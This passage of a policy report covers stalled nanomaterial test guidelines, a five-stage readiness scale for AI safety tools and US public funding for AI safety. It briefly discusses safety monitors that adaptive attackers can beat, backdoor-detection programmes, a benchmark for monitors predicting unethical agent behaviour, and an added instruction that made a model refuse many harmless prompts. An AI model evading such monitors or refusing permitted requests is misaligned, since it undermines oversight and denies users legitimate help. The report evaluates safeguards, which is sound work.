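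The Commission responded with calls for research on the scientific basis for new guidelines. Two of the projects it funded, NanoHarmony and Gov4Nano, together supported thirteen OECD projects, according to RIVM (2024). The two projects organised work that ordinary research grants tend to leave out, such as writing protocols, comparing results across laboratories and keeping scientists in touch with the officials who would vote on the guidelines.

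NanoHarmony supported eight of the thirteen. Its final report, CORDIS's *Towards harmonised test methods for nanomaterials*, says that the planned experiments and laboratory comparisons were complete when the project ended in September 2023, but that all eight guidelines or guidance documents still needed work. The project also produced training material and an online guide to the OECD process, because its survey found that many scientists did not know how the process worked.

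Gov4Nano also ended in 2023. RIVM welcomed the projects' achievements but worried that nobody would have the resources to finish the remaining documents or deal with new needs. *NanoHarmony Publishes White Paper on OECD Test Guideline Development* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2023) summarises the eight recommendations in NanoHarmony's final white paper. One was that OECD countries should provide long-term, dedicated funding to keep guidelines up to date.

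Much like the complaints at GAO's forum, these accounts come largely from people who worked for the projects or hoped for the next grant. Unlike the forum's participants, these people can point to a public record of guidelines.

### How many tests were usable

*Nanomaterials in the European chemicals legislation* (Nielsen, Baun and colleagues, 2021) measured the gap from the perspective of the companies that need the tests. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires companies to register substances sold in quantities above one tonne a year and to supply safety data, with more data for larger volumes. Since January 2020 it has included specific requirements for nanomaterials. The study looked for the best available method for each of the 20 of these requirements that concern physical and chemical properties or environmental effects, and for each of 12 waiving criteria, the conditions under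 which a company may skip a test. It did not cover tests for effects on human health.

| Best method available | Information requirements | Waiving criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Internationally accepted guideline or standard | 3 | 2 |
| Guideline or standard in development | 5 | 2 |
| Established in scientific literature or official guidance | 8 | 1 |
| Other methods, or more research needed | 4 | 3 |
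| No method | 0 | 4 |

Their main result was that 80 per cent of the requirements and just over 40 per cent of the waiving criteria had a usable method. Both figures are totals for the first three rows. Only 15 per cent of the requirements had an internationally accepted test. Half of the methods behind the 80 per cent were in the third row, meaning scientists knew how to do the test but had not turned it into a guideline.

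Even the 15 per cent may be too high. For two of the three requirements in the top row, on how a material breaks down in water, the study lists a guideline that instead measures whether particles stay dispersed. Bleeker, Swart and colleagues (2023), in *Towards harmonisation of testing of nanomaterials for EU regulatory requirements*, judged that one of these two needed further work and that it was unclear whether existing methods suited the other. The score for waiving criteria is slightly too low, because Nielsen and colleagues counted one criterion, that the substance is inorganic, as lacking an established method while noting that it needs none.

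Bleeker and colleagues looked at seven areas of EU law, including cosmetics, food and medicines, and this time included human health. They found 136 information requirements. New or updated OECD documents already dealt with 19, and 62 needed further action. The experts thought 22 of those 62 had problems specific to nanomaterials that mattered in several areas of law, while for 29 it was unclear what work was needed. They stressed that the action needed was usually for laboratories to agree on a common procedure, and that only a few cases might lack any applicable method. The panel included no industry representatives, and many of its members worked on developing such tests.

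### The position in 2025 and 2026

Some of the tests that Nielsen and colleagues found in development have since become guidelines. The OECD approved one for particle size and one for surface area in April 2022, and published another in 2023 on how strongly particles repel water. But the 2025 review still lists as ongoing three projects that were already under way in the 2021 study. They cover solubility, dustiness (how readily a powder gets into the air) and how fast particles dissolve in water.

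Funding did not stop entirely, despite earlier fears. Newer EU projects, including MACRAMÉ, nanoPASS and iCare, took over some of the work and the annual workshops, and held a joint meeting at the OECD in Paris in June 2025. These projects also have end dates. In June 2024, EU environment ministers called for suitable funding and a European strategy for test methods and their validation, according to the German environment ministry (BMUV) page *Council of the EU*. The Dutch government held a conference on the idea in January 2025, and that November RIVM still described the work as building support and designing a way to govern it.

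### Why the tests stalled

Universities promote people for publications and grants, so a researcher gains more from starting a new method than from spending years getting other laboratories to repeat an old one. Short contracts make this worse, since the person who knows the method best may have left before the comments arrive. Pohl and colleagues point to some incentives, such as more citations and useful contacts, but these are modest compared with the time required.

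The legal duty to test gave companies a reason to want accepted methods, which they had lacked before. The European Chemicals Agency's experts used the requirements in REACH to draw up the Malta Initiative's first priorities. Companies also save money when one test satisfies many governments, which helps explain why staff of the chemical companies BASF and Solvay sit on the initiative's board.

The duty took effect before many of the tests were ready, however. Seven months after the 2020 deadline, the agency had registrations for 52 substances in nanoscale form, about a sixth of the number it expected. Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, partly blamed the lack of fully developed methods and asked for more time. Two environmental organisations replied that a lack of guidance did not explain the missing registrations, and wanted the agency to keep such products off the market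 until companies supplied a minimum set of data. The agency said companies could register without an agreed test for every requirement. The results of Nielsen and colleagues give each side some support, since most requirements had a workable method but few had an accepted one.

Lack of funding was therefore one of several causes. The absence of a regular funder for validation is well documented, and guidelines did follow once the EU paid for the work. But NanoHarmony's survey also identified ignorance of the process as a major hurdle, and training can reduce that much more cheaply than a new fund can. The survey was not representative, and small firms and commercial testing laboratories were among the groups that rarely answered. Some of the remaining tests are also scientifically hard. For example, laboratories still struggle to tell carbon-based nanoparticles from the natural organic matter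 in soil, and a validation grant would not solve that.

### Where AI differs

The largest difference is that AI models change much faster than nanomaterials. A titanium dioxide particle of a given size and coating is the same material it was ten years ago, so a guideline that took eight years to agree on is still useful. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and a test written for one generation may be too easy for the next or miss what is new about it. Nanomaterials have a milder version of this problem. New ones combine several components, and the Malta Initiative plans to widen its scope to include these "advanced materials", but older substances such as carbon black are still sold and still need testing.

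Rules for judging tests can last much longer than the tests. The OECD's guidance on validation dates from 2005 and is still being revised, according to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34*, a session description for a 2026 toxicology congress. Equivalent guidance for AI might specify how many independent teams must reproduce a result, and on how many models, without fixing the test questions.

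Publishing a safety test can also make it less reliable for AI, because a developer can train a model on the test, on purpose or by accident, and raise the model's score without making it safer. Chemistry doesn't have this problem, since a nanoparticle behaves the same whether or not its maker has read the guideline. Open protocols make mutual acceptance possible for chemicals, but an AI scheme would probably have to keep some test material secret and trust somebody to hold it.

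Trials across several laboratories should be cheaper for software, because nobody has to ship particles or keep animals, and a team can rerun a test in hours or days. That would shorten the stage that had no regular funder in nanotechnology. The teams would still need access to the model, which for a commercial system usually depends on the company whose product they are testing.

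## How to rate the readiness of an AI safety tool

A programme officer or legislative aide has to judge each AI safety tool from papers, code and company statements, because these tools have no equivalent of the OECD's list of Test Guidelines. Readiness scales for machine learning help, but the most detailed one relies on records that outsiders rarely see. A shorter, five-stage scale is easier to apply: a published result, reusable code, a trial on a current model, use in one product, and use with ongoing maintenance across products and model versions.

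### Existing scales

The nine technology readiness levels suit hardware better than AI. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) point out that a military AI system can reach TRL 7, a prototype working in the field, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They would also require alignment with commanders' intentions, confidence justified by tests, governance, suitable data, and trained users.

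Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, rebuilt the scale for machine learning, borrowing from spacecraft engineering. Their levels run from 0 to 9, and a review panel decides whether a project moves up:

- At Levels 0 to 2, researchers take an idea as far as a test on simulated data or public benchmarks.
- At Level 3, they replace quick research code with a sound prototype.
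- At Level 4, they try the prototype on real data and measure things users care about, such as false positives and computing cost.
- At Level 5, the research team hands the work to a product team.
- At Levels 6 and 7, engineers bring the code up to product quality and connect it to existing systems.
- At Level 8, they run final checks, including a shadow test, in which the software processes live data but nobody acts on its output.
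- At Level 9, the software is in use and engineers monitor it for decline.

Lavin and colleagues say that people sometimes call the handover at Level 5 "the valley of death", because managers struggle to find resources for the levels after it. GAO's participants used the same phrase for a shortage of outside money. The gap at Level 5 can occur between two teams in the same company, where public grants play no part. The evidence that the scale improves projects comes from its developers' own case studies, including one on a camera network that identifies meteors for NASA.

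Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, merged this scale with two others so that a reader could rate a project from a written description. Their nine levels depend mainly on whether the evidence comes from a laboratory, a realistic setting or live operation. The procedure below includes several of their rules against generous ratings.

Several scales from 2026 are specific to AI assurance. *Beyond Training* (2026) sorts 20 ways of governing a model while it runs, including output filters, by whether someone could deploy them today, soon, only after more research, or not at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by feasibility and finds that those most needed to verify a treaty are still in research and development. Both rate kinds of technique rather than individual tools. This is too coarse for a funding decision, because output filtering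 can be ready today even if most individual filters are not.

### The five stages

| Stage | Evidence that admits a tool | Nearest levels in Lavin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published result | A paper or report defines the harm, the test and the measure, and compares the tool with an alternative | 2 |
| 2. Reusable code | People outside the original team install a fixed version and reproduce the main result without help | 3 |
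| 3. Trial on a current model | A team runs the tool with a model now in commercial use, on real or closely realistic traffic, and reports misses, false alarms, delay and cost | 4 to 8 |
| 4. Service in one product | The tool affects what happens to users of a named product, and a named person or team is responsible for it | 9 |
| 5. Service maintained across products and model versions | At least two products rely on the tool, and it has passed its tests again after a change of model | 9, after at least one return to an earlier level |

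Stage 3 covers five of the older levels because outsiders can rarely tell them apart. A tool that completes Stage 3 is deployable, meaning it can run in a real product at acceptable cost, speed and error rate, as long as someone takes responsibility for maintaining it. Stages 2 and 3 most closely match the middle stages in which nanotechnology projects reportedly ran out of money.

The scale also works for evaluation software, which tests a model instead of watching its users. Such a tool is in service when a developer or regulator runs it routinely and uses the results, for example to decide whether to release a model. For these tools, a false alarm means that a safe model fails the test.

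To rate a tool:

1. **Define the claim.** Write down the version, the harm, the AI model and the languages. Vasquez and colleagues rate a project at the breadth it claims, so a filter tested only in English gets a lower rating if its makers present it as multilingual.
2. **Find the highest stage with evidence.** Count what somebody has done and ignore plans. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) applies a similar rule to assurance frameworks, which earn credit for supplying a usable template but none for telling an organisation that it ought to have one.
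3. **Rate the essential parts separately and take the lowest.** A new filter built on a well-proven language model does not inherit that model's maturity.
4. **Choose the lower stage when in doubt.** If a company keeps its evidence private, record the stage that outsiders can confirm and note that the true stage may be higher. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives inadequate access a rating of its own, which keeps "we could not look" separate from "we looked and it failed".
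5. **Date the rating and have a second person repeat it.** *Beyond Training* used a technical expert from another field for this, on seven of its 20 mechanisms.

Vasquez and colleagues treat silence about a possible weakness as neutral. That makes sense for software that reads short descriptions, but it is too lenient for somebody deciding whether to rely on a safety tool. If a paper gives no false-alarm rate, the tool has not completed stage 3.

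### An invented example: false alarms at scale

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It therefore raises 95 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones.

The developer adds a second check that runs only on conversations the filter has flagged. This check keeps 95 per cent of the true alarms and removes 99.5 per cent of the false ones. The last row of the table assumes that a person spends five minutes on each alarm and works eight hours a day.

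| | Filter alone | Filter plus second check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught, out of 100 | 95 | About 90 |
| False alarms a day | About 100,000 | About 500 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.1 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Reviewers needed | About 1,040 | About 6 |

The filter is publishable on its own. On a typical research test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations, it would catch 950 of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 10 of the harmless ones, so 99 per cent of its alarms would be true. When the same filter runs on the chatbot, a much smaller share of its alarms are true, because harmful conversations are much rarer in real traffic. Mistaking the test figure for the real one is called the base-rate fallacy.

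No developer could use the filter alone, because they would have to either employ a thousand reviewers or block 100,000 innocent conversations a day. With the second check, a small team can read every alarm, though the system misses about five more conversations. The computing cost is also manageable, because only 1 per cent of traffic reaches the second check. Even if that check costs 100 times as much per conversation as the filter, it only doubles the bill.

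Real systems have followed the same path. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier published filter refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic and added 23 per cent to computing costs, which limited its use, while a two-stage version flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic in a shadow test.

The invented rate of harm is one conversation in 100,000. For comparison, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01 per cent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05 per cent signs of suicidal thinking. Even if the rate of harm were 0.05 per cent, the filter alone would raise about 21 false alarms for every true one.

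The assumed rate of bad cases can determine whether a tool passes. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical behaviour from the early part of a record, assumes that 8 per cent of cases are bad. To pass, a monitor must miss no more than a quarter of the bad cases, and at least 70 per cent of its alarms must be correct. None of the models tested met both requirements. The invented filter would pass easily, with 89 per cent of its alarms correct at that rate, but would still be useless on the chatbot.

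The example depends on the second check removing 99.5 per cent of the filter's false alarms, which are the harmless conversations that look most suspicious. A check that does this well on ordinary traffic may do much worse on those. If it removed only 90 per cent, 10,000 false alarms a day would remain. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) therefore compares the false refusals of combined safeguards with the number expected if their mistakes were independent. False alarms add up when any one of several safeguards can block a conversation, but in the example both checks must flag it.

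A small test cannot establish error rates this low. If a team tries the two checks on 2,000 harmless conversations and sees no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15 per cent, or 15,000 false alarms a day. The team would need about 60,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms to be reasonably sure of staying under 500 a day. This is a good reason to require real or realistic traffic at stage 3.

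Misses are harder to count, because a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would almost certainly contain none of the ten harmful ones. The team has to insert its own harmful examples and count how many get through. The share of traffic a filter blocks can't replace this test. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents, warns that this share is not an error rate unless someone has established which decisions were right.

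### Other requirements that papers seldom test

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure by researchers at Australia's national science agency, describes a mismatch between research and operations. Researchers often assume that they can test offline and see inside the model, and that attackers have limited abilities. Power grids and hospitals run continuously, and their operators depend on components they cannot inspect and have little time for testing.

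**Delay.** *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) notes that an accurate filter can still be too slow, because it often has to finish before the user sees a reply. Average speed is a poor guide because it can hide the slowest checks. On a single processor, *Persona Guardrail* completed 90 per cent of its checks within its target of a tenth of a second at every load tested, but the slowest 1 per cent missed the target once requests reached 30 a second. A service with ten million conversations a day would average about 116 a second, and more at busy hours.

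**Computing cost.** Checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of a service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). A rater should look for the cost per conversation on the model the product uses.

**Unfamiliar inputs and adaptive attackers.** Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that monitors trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. They improved performance on long inputs but could not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. Testing a tool against a fixed list of known attacks can only show that it stops those attacks. Stage 3 should therefore include testers who know how the tool works and have the time and motivation to beat it.

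*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that operators write down how many false alarms and misses they will tolerate, then reset their alert thresholds on a schedule and after every model update. A rater can ask when the operator last reset them.

Documentation and a named maintainer are signs that a tool is ready for use. Lavin and colleagues give each project a card that names an owner and a reviewer for both the research and the product. The card also lists assumptions and known failures, such as a medical tool's need for retraining if the hospital changes its imaging equipment. A missing name is easy to spot, and it is a strong warning because nobody has the job of noticing when a model update breaks the tool.

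### How ratings go wrong

Raters often treat an open-source release as evidence of use. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run the code for 31 language-model safety benchmarks published between late 2022 and late 2024, allowing four hours for each attempt. Only 39 per cent ran without modification, and only 16 per cent had flawless installation guides. They found no significant improvement over the period.

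Most of these benchmarks would therefore be unlikely to qualify for stage 2, which requires the main result and not just a working example. Citation counts would not have reliably identified the better ones. Benchmarks with ready-to-run code received more citations, but so did those with prominent authors, and measures of code quality made no difference. Citations also come mostly from other researchers, so they are weak evidence that a company uses a tool.

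People can also mistake a high benchmark score for reliability. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 collections of prompts to train and test a classifier that detects malicious prompts. The classifier had a 99.6 per cent chance of ranking a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, but a 91.2 per cent chance when Fomin held back a whole collection for testing. Many collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so the classifier could score well by recognising which collection a prompt came from. Even the lower figure cannot be used to tell how many false alarms a product would produce, because 47 per cent of the prompts in the pool were malicious.

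The fall can be much larger. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the filter with the best overall accuracy scored 57 percentage points lower on 145 newly written prompts than on 1,300 public ones. Some of that fall may be because the new prompts were harder, since they disguised their purpose and many public ones were openly harmful. Either way, the ranking on public prompts was a bad guide to which filter to buy.

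The opposite mistake is to see a tool working at one large company and conclude that everybody has it. Google DeepMind's monitors read the internal activity of the model they watch. A downstream developer (a firm or agency that builds products on somebody else's model) usually cannot see that activity if it rents the model over the internet, so it has to rely on whatever protection the supplier includes. A developer using an open model can see inside it, but often gets no built-in filter. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a report on a meeting of more than 45 specialists, adds that tools for open models often duplicate one another and do not work together. One company's success therefore puts the tool at stage 4 for that company's product, but does not establish its stage for other developers.

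Impressive demonstrations also inflate ratings. When Vasquez and colleagues had a language model rate ten graduate theses on a version of the TRL scale adapted for AI, it put six of them at level 7. One of those six had only reconstructed a single object with a real camera. The model's ratings averaged 6.2, while the researchers' own stricter method averaged 4.5. There were no expert ratings to check either method against, but student theses are rarely one step from deployment. The stricter method also had an error at first, when one of its components treated a model's public availability online as a trial with real users.

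Finally, readiness is different from value. One safeguard in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse, blocked none of the harmful requests. With it, the model left 39 of 100 harmless prompts unanswered, compared with 8 when it had no safeguard. Such an instruction is cheap, fast and easy to maintain, so it could reach stage 5 without making anybody safer. Raters should therefore assess how much harm a tool prevents before they rate its readiness.

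### Whether a ladder suits tools that need repeated testing

Browne and Bailey argue that an AI system that was ready at deployment can become "un-ready" as its data or the model changes, whereas a readiness scale implies that a tool keeps the level it has reached. Lavin and colleagues' scale accounts for this by returning any changed part of a deployed version to Level 7 or earlier. They criticise the traditional TRLs for treating such returns as failures.

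The five stages need the same rule, so that a tool returns to stage 3 when the underlying model changes and stays there until it passes its trial again. A filter that reads only text may need a new threshold and new tests, while a monitor trained on a model's internal activity usually needs retraining, because a new model represents the same text differently.

A rating should state both the tool's stage of readiness and how long revalidation takes. Suppose a supplier replaces its model every three months, and revalidating the tool for each new model takes a six-week trial. The tool then has a valid rating only about half the time, however good it is, and the developer must either delay each new model or run it without a tested safeguard. If the trial takes two days, the stage alone describes the tool's readiness reasonably well.

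Stage 5 has a separate weakness, because it requires both durability and spread. A company might maintain an excellent monitor through ten model versions in a single product, and the monitor would still be at stage 4. Use in only one product is not a defect for the company, but it limits the monitor's value to a public funder because the spillovers stay small.

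## Where public money for AI safety goes, stage by stage

Governments publish what they spend on AI research and on testing AI models, but their budgets rarely show how much goes to the stages between a published result and a tool in use. In the United States, the civilian spending that outsiders can trace is modest, and most of it pays for university research or government tests of models built by others. This resembles the gap in GAO's figure, but it may partly reflect how agencies record their spending.

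### How to count the money

Any count of public funding for AI safety depends on how safety is defined. A narrow definition covers work that makes AI systems more robust, easier to understand or easier to control. A broader definition that also includes fairness and privacy can increase the total by half.

The next step is to decide which of the five stages each programme pays for. This should depend on the work funded rather than the recipient, because a university can harden code and a company can do basic research. If a programme covers several stages and does not report the split, the count should show its spending on each stage as a range. Dividing the money evenly would assume that some of it goes to the middle stages, and the count is meant to test whether those stages receive little funding.

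Research grants and government testing should be counted separately. A grant pays people to invent or improve a tool, while a testing budget pays officials to use tools on companies' models. Testing therefore mostly counts as service (stage 4 or 5), although officials often have to build the tests first. A government can spend heavily on testing without any company receiving a tool it can use.

Double counting is the most common mistake, because the same dollars appear in several documents. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) received $51 million for AI in fiscal 2025 but committed only about $38 million to salaries, contracts and other costs, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. In 2026 it received $56 million and planned to commit $70 million, including money left over from earlier years. Adding the 2025 appropriation to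 the 2026 commitments counts about $13 million twice.

Joint programmes cause the same problem. NSF funded its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme partly with money from Open Philanthropy, a private funder. A count can include that money as public spending or as philanthropy, but not both.

### Research grants

*Trust Issues*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, gives a detailed count of US research grants from fiscal 2018 to 2022. It covers the NSF directorate that funds most of the agency's AI research. The researchers searched NSF's public database for terms such as "machine learning" and found about 1,000 grants a year, many of which had little to do with AI. They drew 100 at random from each year, read the 500 titles and abstracts, and sorted the grants by hand according to their main purpose.

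Trustworthy AI was the main purpose of about 10 to 15 per cent of the AI money in most years, with no clear trend. Robustness and safety received about 6 per cent, and interpretability and fairness about 2 per cent each. Privacy's share rose from under 1 per cent in 2018 to 5 or 6 per cent in 2022. Including grants with only a partial focus on these subjects raised trustworthy AI's share to about 18 per cent.

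Programmes devoted to trustworthy AI had only about $20 million a year, compared with nearly $800 million for all AI research at NSF. Most of the relevant grants therefore probably came from general programmes, and a count based on programme titles would have missed them. If 10 to 15 per cent of the $800 million went to trustworthy AI, the total was $80 million to $120 million a year. The narrow definition, which includes only robustness and interpretability, gives about $64 million. Both estimates are rough because the sample covered one directorate, while the $800 million covered the whole agency.

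The sample was also small. Even if all 100 grants in a year had been about AI, a 6 per cent share would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and a 2 per cent share might represent one or two grants, so the five-year averages are more reliable than the yearly changes. FAS warned that the sorting relied on individual judgement and that an abstract may leave out aims described in the full application.

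The main weakness of the FAS analysis for this question is that it sorted grants by subject and did not record whether each project was meant to produce a paper, maintained software or a trial with users. NSF mostly pays academics to do research, so most of the money probably belongs in stage 1, with some in stage 2. FAS published its list of sampled grants, so a second team could estimate the split in a few weeks by sorting the same 500 abstracts by stage.

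It would still be an estimate for an earlier period. The last fiscal year in the study ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the sample is of little use for judging research on current chatbots. NSF's overall budget for 2027 is also unsettled. According to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the White House requested $3.96 billion, while the House bill provides $7 billion and the Senate bill $8.83 billion, compared with $8.75 billion in 2026. The White House request would concentrate money on AI and quantum research, so AI safety grants might not fall in proportion to the total. The foundation also describes growing concern in Congress that agencies don't spend the money they are given, which is another reason to check awards as well as budgets.

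Congress also provided $30 million in 2026 for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data. The resource is open to all AI researchers, not just those working on safety, so counting the full $30 million as safety money would exaggerate the total.

### What CAISI receives

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body within NIST, has a clearer budget. Congress approved its 2026 funding in January, and the president signed the act on 23 January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the accompanying instructions, under which NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI. FedScoop's *CAISI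 would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in each of the two previous years.

NIST and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, use higher figures for CAISI's current budget. NIST's submission uses a base of $11 million within an AI budget of $56 million, each $1 million above the figure in Congress's instructions. IFP uses about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan that CAISI received for 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The loan gives CAISI's staff more to spend, but a future appropriation that repays it would not be new money for safety.

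For 2027 the administration requested either $27 million or $28 million, depending on the document. NIST's submission supports $27 million, made up of the $11 million base and an increase of $16 million. In June, Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, showed an increase from $11 million to $28 million. The difference almost certainly comes from an inflation adjustment to the whole AI budget:

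| NIST's AI budget | $ million |
|---|---|
| Enacted for 2026 | 56.0 |
| Inflation adjustment | 0.9 |
| Increase for CAISI | 16.1 |
| Requested for 2027 | 73.0 |

The budget rises by $17 million in total, and the June slides appear to show all of it going to CAISI. Only $16 million of the increase is for CAISI's programme, so $27 million is the better figure. AI was the only part of NIST for which the administration requested an increase. The administration proposed cutting NIST's overall budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, although more than half of that cut came from not renewing one-off projects that Congress had chosen.

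The increase would mainly pay for more testing. NIST allotted $11 million to rapid tests of new American and foreign models, and $5 million to research and published evaluations. It expected to publish 8 reports on leading models in 2027 instead of 4, and 12 a year instead of 5 from 2029. NIST therefore measures success by the number of reports, and a tool that companies adopted would not count.

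The submission also shows that little of the $16.1 million increase would reach a university team or a small company with a promising filter. About $5.1 million would pay for salaries and benefits. Research and development contracts would receive $3.0 million and grants $0.8 million, together less than a quarter of the increase. The rest would go to computing and communications, equipment and other services.

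Only part of CAISI's work is about safety. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas: spreading the use of AI in the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The last two are closest to the safety tools discussed here. CAISI's $10 million is therefore an upper limit on what it spends on safety.

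NIST has about $45 million for AI outside CAISI. The money pays for measurement research, guidelines and standards, and some of it may help tools through stages 2 and 3. A standard test method, for example, can save each company from having to invent its own. The budget does not separate this work from more basic research.

### The 2027 money has not arrived

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but Congress has not passed a full-year budget for NIST or NSF. On 1 September, the House approved a stopgap that funds the government until 11 December (Heckman, 2026, *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill*). Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on 30 November that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. The White House had suggested one lasting until 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February. By 3 December, Senate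 leaders were preparing to combine a stopgap with the annual defence bill and other legislation (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

A stopgap generally keeps agencies at their existing funding levels, so unless Congress writes in an exception, CAISI will probably stay at about its 2026 level for the first months of fiscal 2027. The delay matters more for CAISI than for most agencies because it tests new models, and developers may release several important ones before the increase arrives.

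The House version of the 2027 bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725 million, less than the $729 million requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November as a draft for members to amend. The introduction to its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST and NSF in general terms but gives no amount for CAISI. Congress usually sets amounts as small as CAISI's in its detailed instructions to each agency. The House and Senate still have to agree on a final version.

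A separate House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would put CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation permits Congress to provide money but does not provide any, so this sum should not count as spending. The annual amount is $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027.

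The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million a year, but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 in June. Members added interpretability research and the assessment of AI systems that do AI research by themselves to CAISI's duties, but did not increase the authorised sum. At a hearing in July, Obernolte again said that CAISI needed closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed that CAISI could use more resources but did not name a figure. He said the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector.

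### How much CAISI would need

IFP estimated the cost of the work that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned to CAISI. A "limited" CAISI would need $26 million a year for basic evaluations, baseline standards and some monitoring of foreign models. An "equipped" one, able to do everything in the plan, would need $84 million:

| Work | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
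| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | 10.2 |
| Leadership, support staff, computing, contracts and overhead | About 32 |

IFP estimated the staff each task required, partly by asking evaluation organisations and comparing staff numbers at similar bodies. It then assumed a cost of about $350,000 for each technical employee, including overheads. The result depends heavily on the staff numbers, which are a matter of judgement. IFP also campaigns for more funding, and it signed an April letter asking Congress for an increase, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of companies, universities and advocacy groups. IFP published its assumptions and a spreadsheet, so readers can test how different numbers would change the estimate.

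IFP seems too optimistic in expecting most of the engineering work on evaluations to come early because a finished test "can run for many years before needing major updates". That may be true of tests for stable hazards, such as knowledge of a particular pathogen, but it is less plausible for tests of hacking ability or of resistance to new attacks. IFP itself argues that two models released in spring 2026 made the administration's request inadequate. If tests become outdated quickly, CAISI would have to keep paying to rebuild them, and $84 million could be too low.

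Even the larger budget would do little for outside developers of safety tools. IFP sets contracts and grants at 10 per cent of staff and overhead costs, or about $7 million of the $84 million. It kept staffing for research on backdoors and hostile inputs low because it expects others to do much of that work outside government. The $84 million is therefore an estimate of what the government needs to understand and test AI models, rather than the cost of taking safety tools through their middle stages.

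### Defence research and small-business grants

Defence and intelligence agencies also pay for AI safety tools. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, funded GARD, a programme on defending models against deceptive inputs. Its later programme, SABER, develops teams and methods for attacking military AI systems under realistic conditions. IARPA, DARPA's counterpart for the intelligence agencies, funded TrojAI, which looked for backdoors in trained models. GARD and TrojAI belong mainly in stages 1 and 2, while SABER is closer to stage 3.

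These programmes could fill much of an apparent gap in the civilian figures. DARPA often pays for prototypes, and the military can buy the results, as it did with early semiconductors. An analyst would need the value and purpose of each contract to count this money by stage, and some of the later-stage work may be secret.

The AI Action Plan recommended another DARPA programme, with CAISI and NSF, on interpretability, control and robustness. The plan gave no budget, and IFP points out that its recommendations do not bind agencies, so the programme counts as zero in a budget table until an agency funds it. IFP also thinks that a CAISI with $26 million would lack the staff to work with DARPA. The administration requested almost exactly that amount, so CAISI might be unable to join the programme even if Congress grants the request in full.

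SBIR's Phase II grants to small companies would be a natural way to pay for stages 2 and 3. The programme's legal authority lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it when it wrote the 2026 budget in January. Congress still told NASA to spend at least 3.2 per cent of its outside research budget on small businesses, which protected some money at one agency, most of it presumably for space technology. Anyone comparing SBIR awards before and after the lapse has to allow for the interruption, or they will mistake its effects for a lack of interest in safety tools.

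### Other countries

The United Kingdom spends much more on its equivalent of CAISI, the AI Security Institute, but estimates of the difference vary. SIIA, a software trade association, said in a statement published by Senator Young's office that the British institute had ten times the staff and funding of its American counterpart, which implies a budget of about $100 million a year. IFP calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British institute's share of total government spending. US federal spending is roughly four times British public spending, so IFP's figure implies a British budget of more than $200 million. The two sources may be counting different years or costs.

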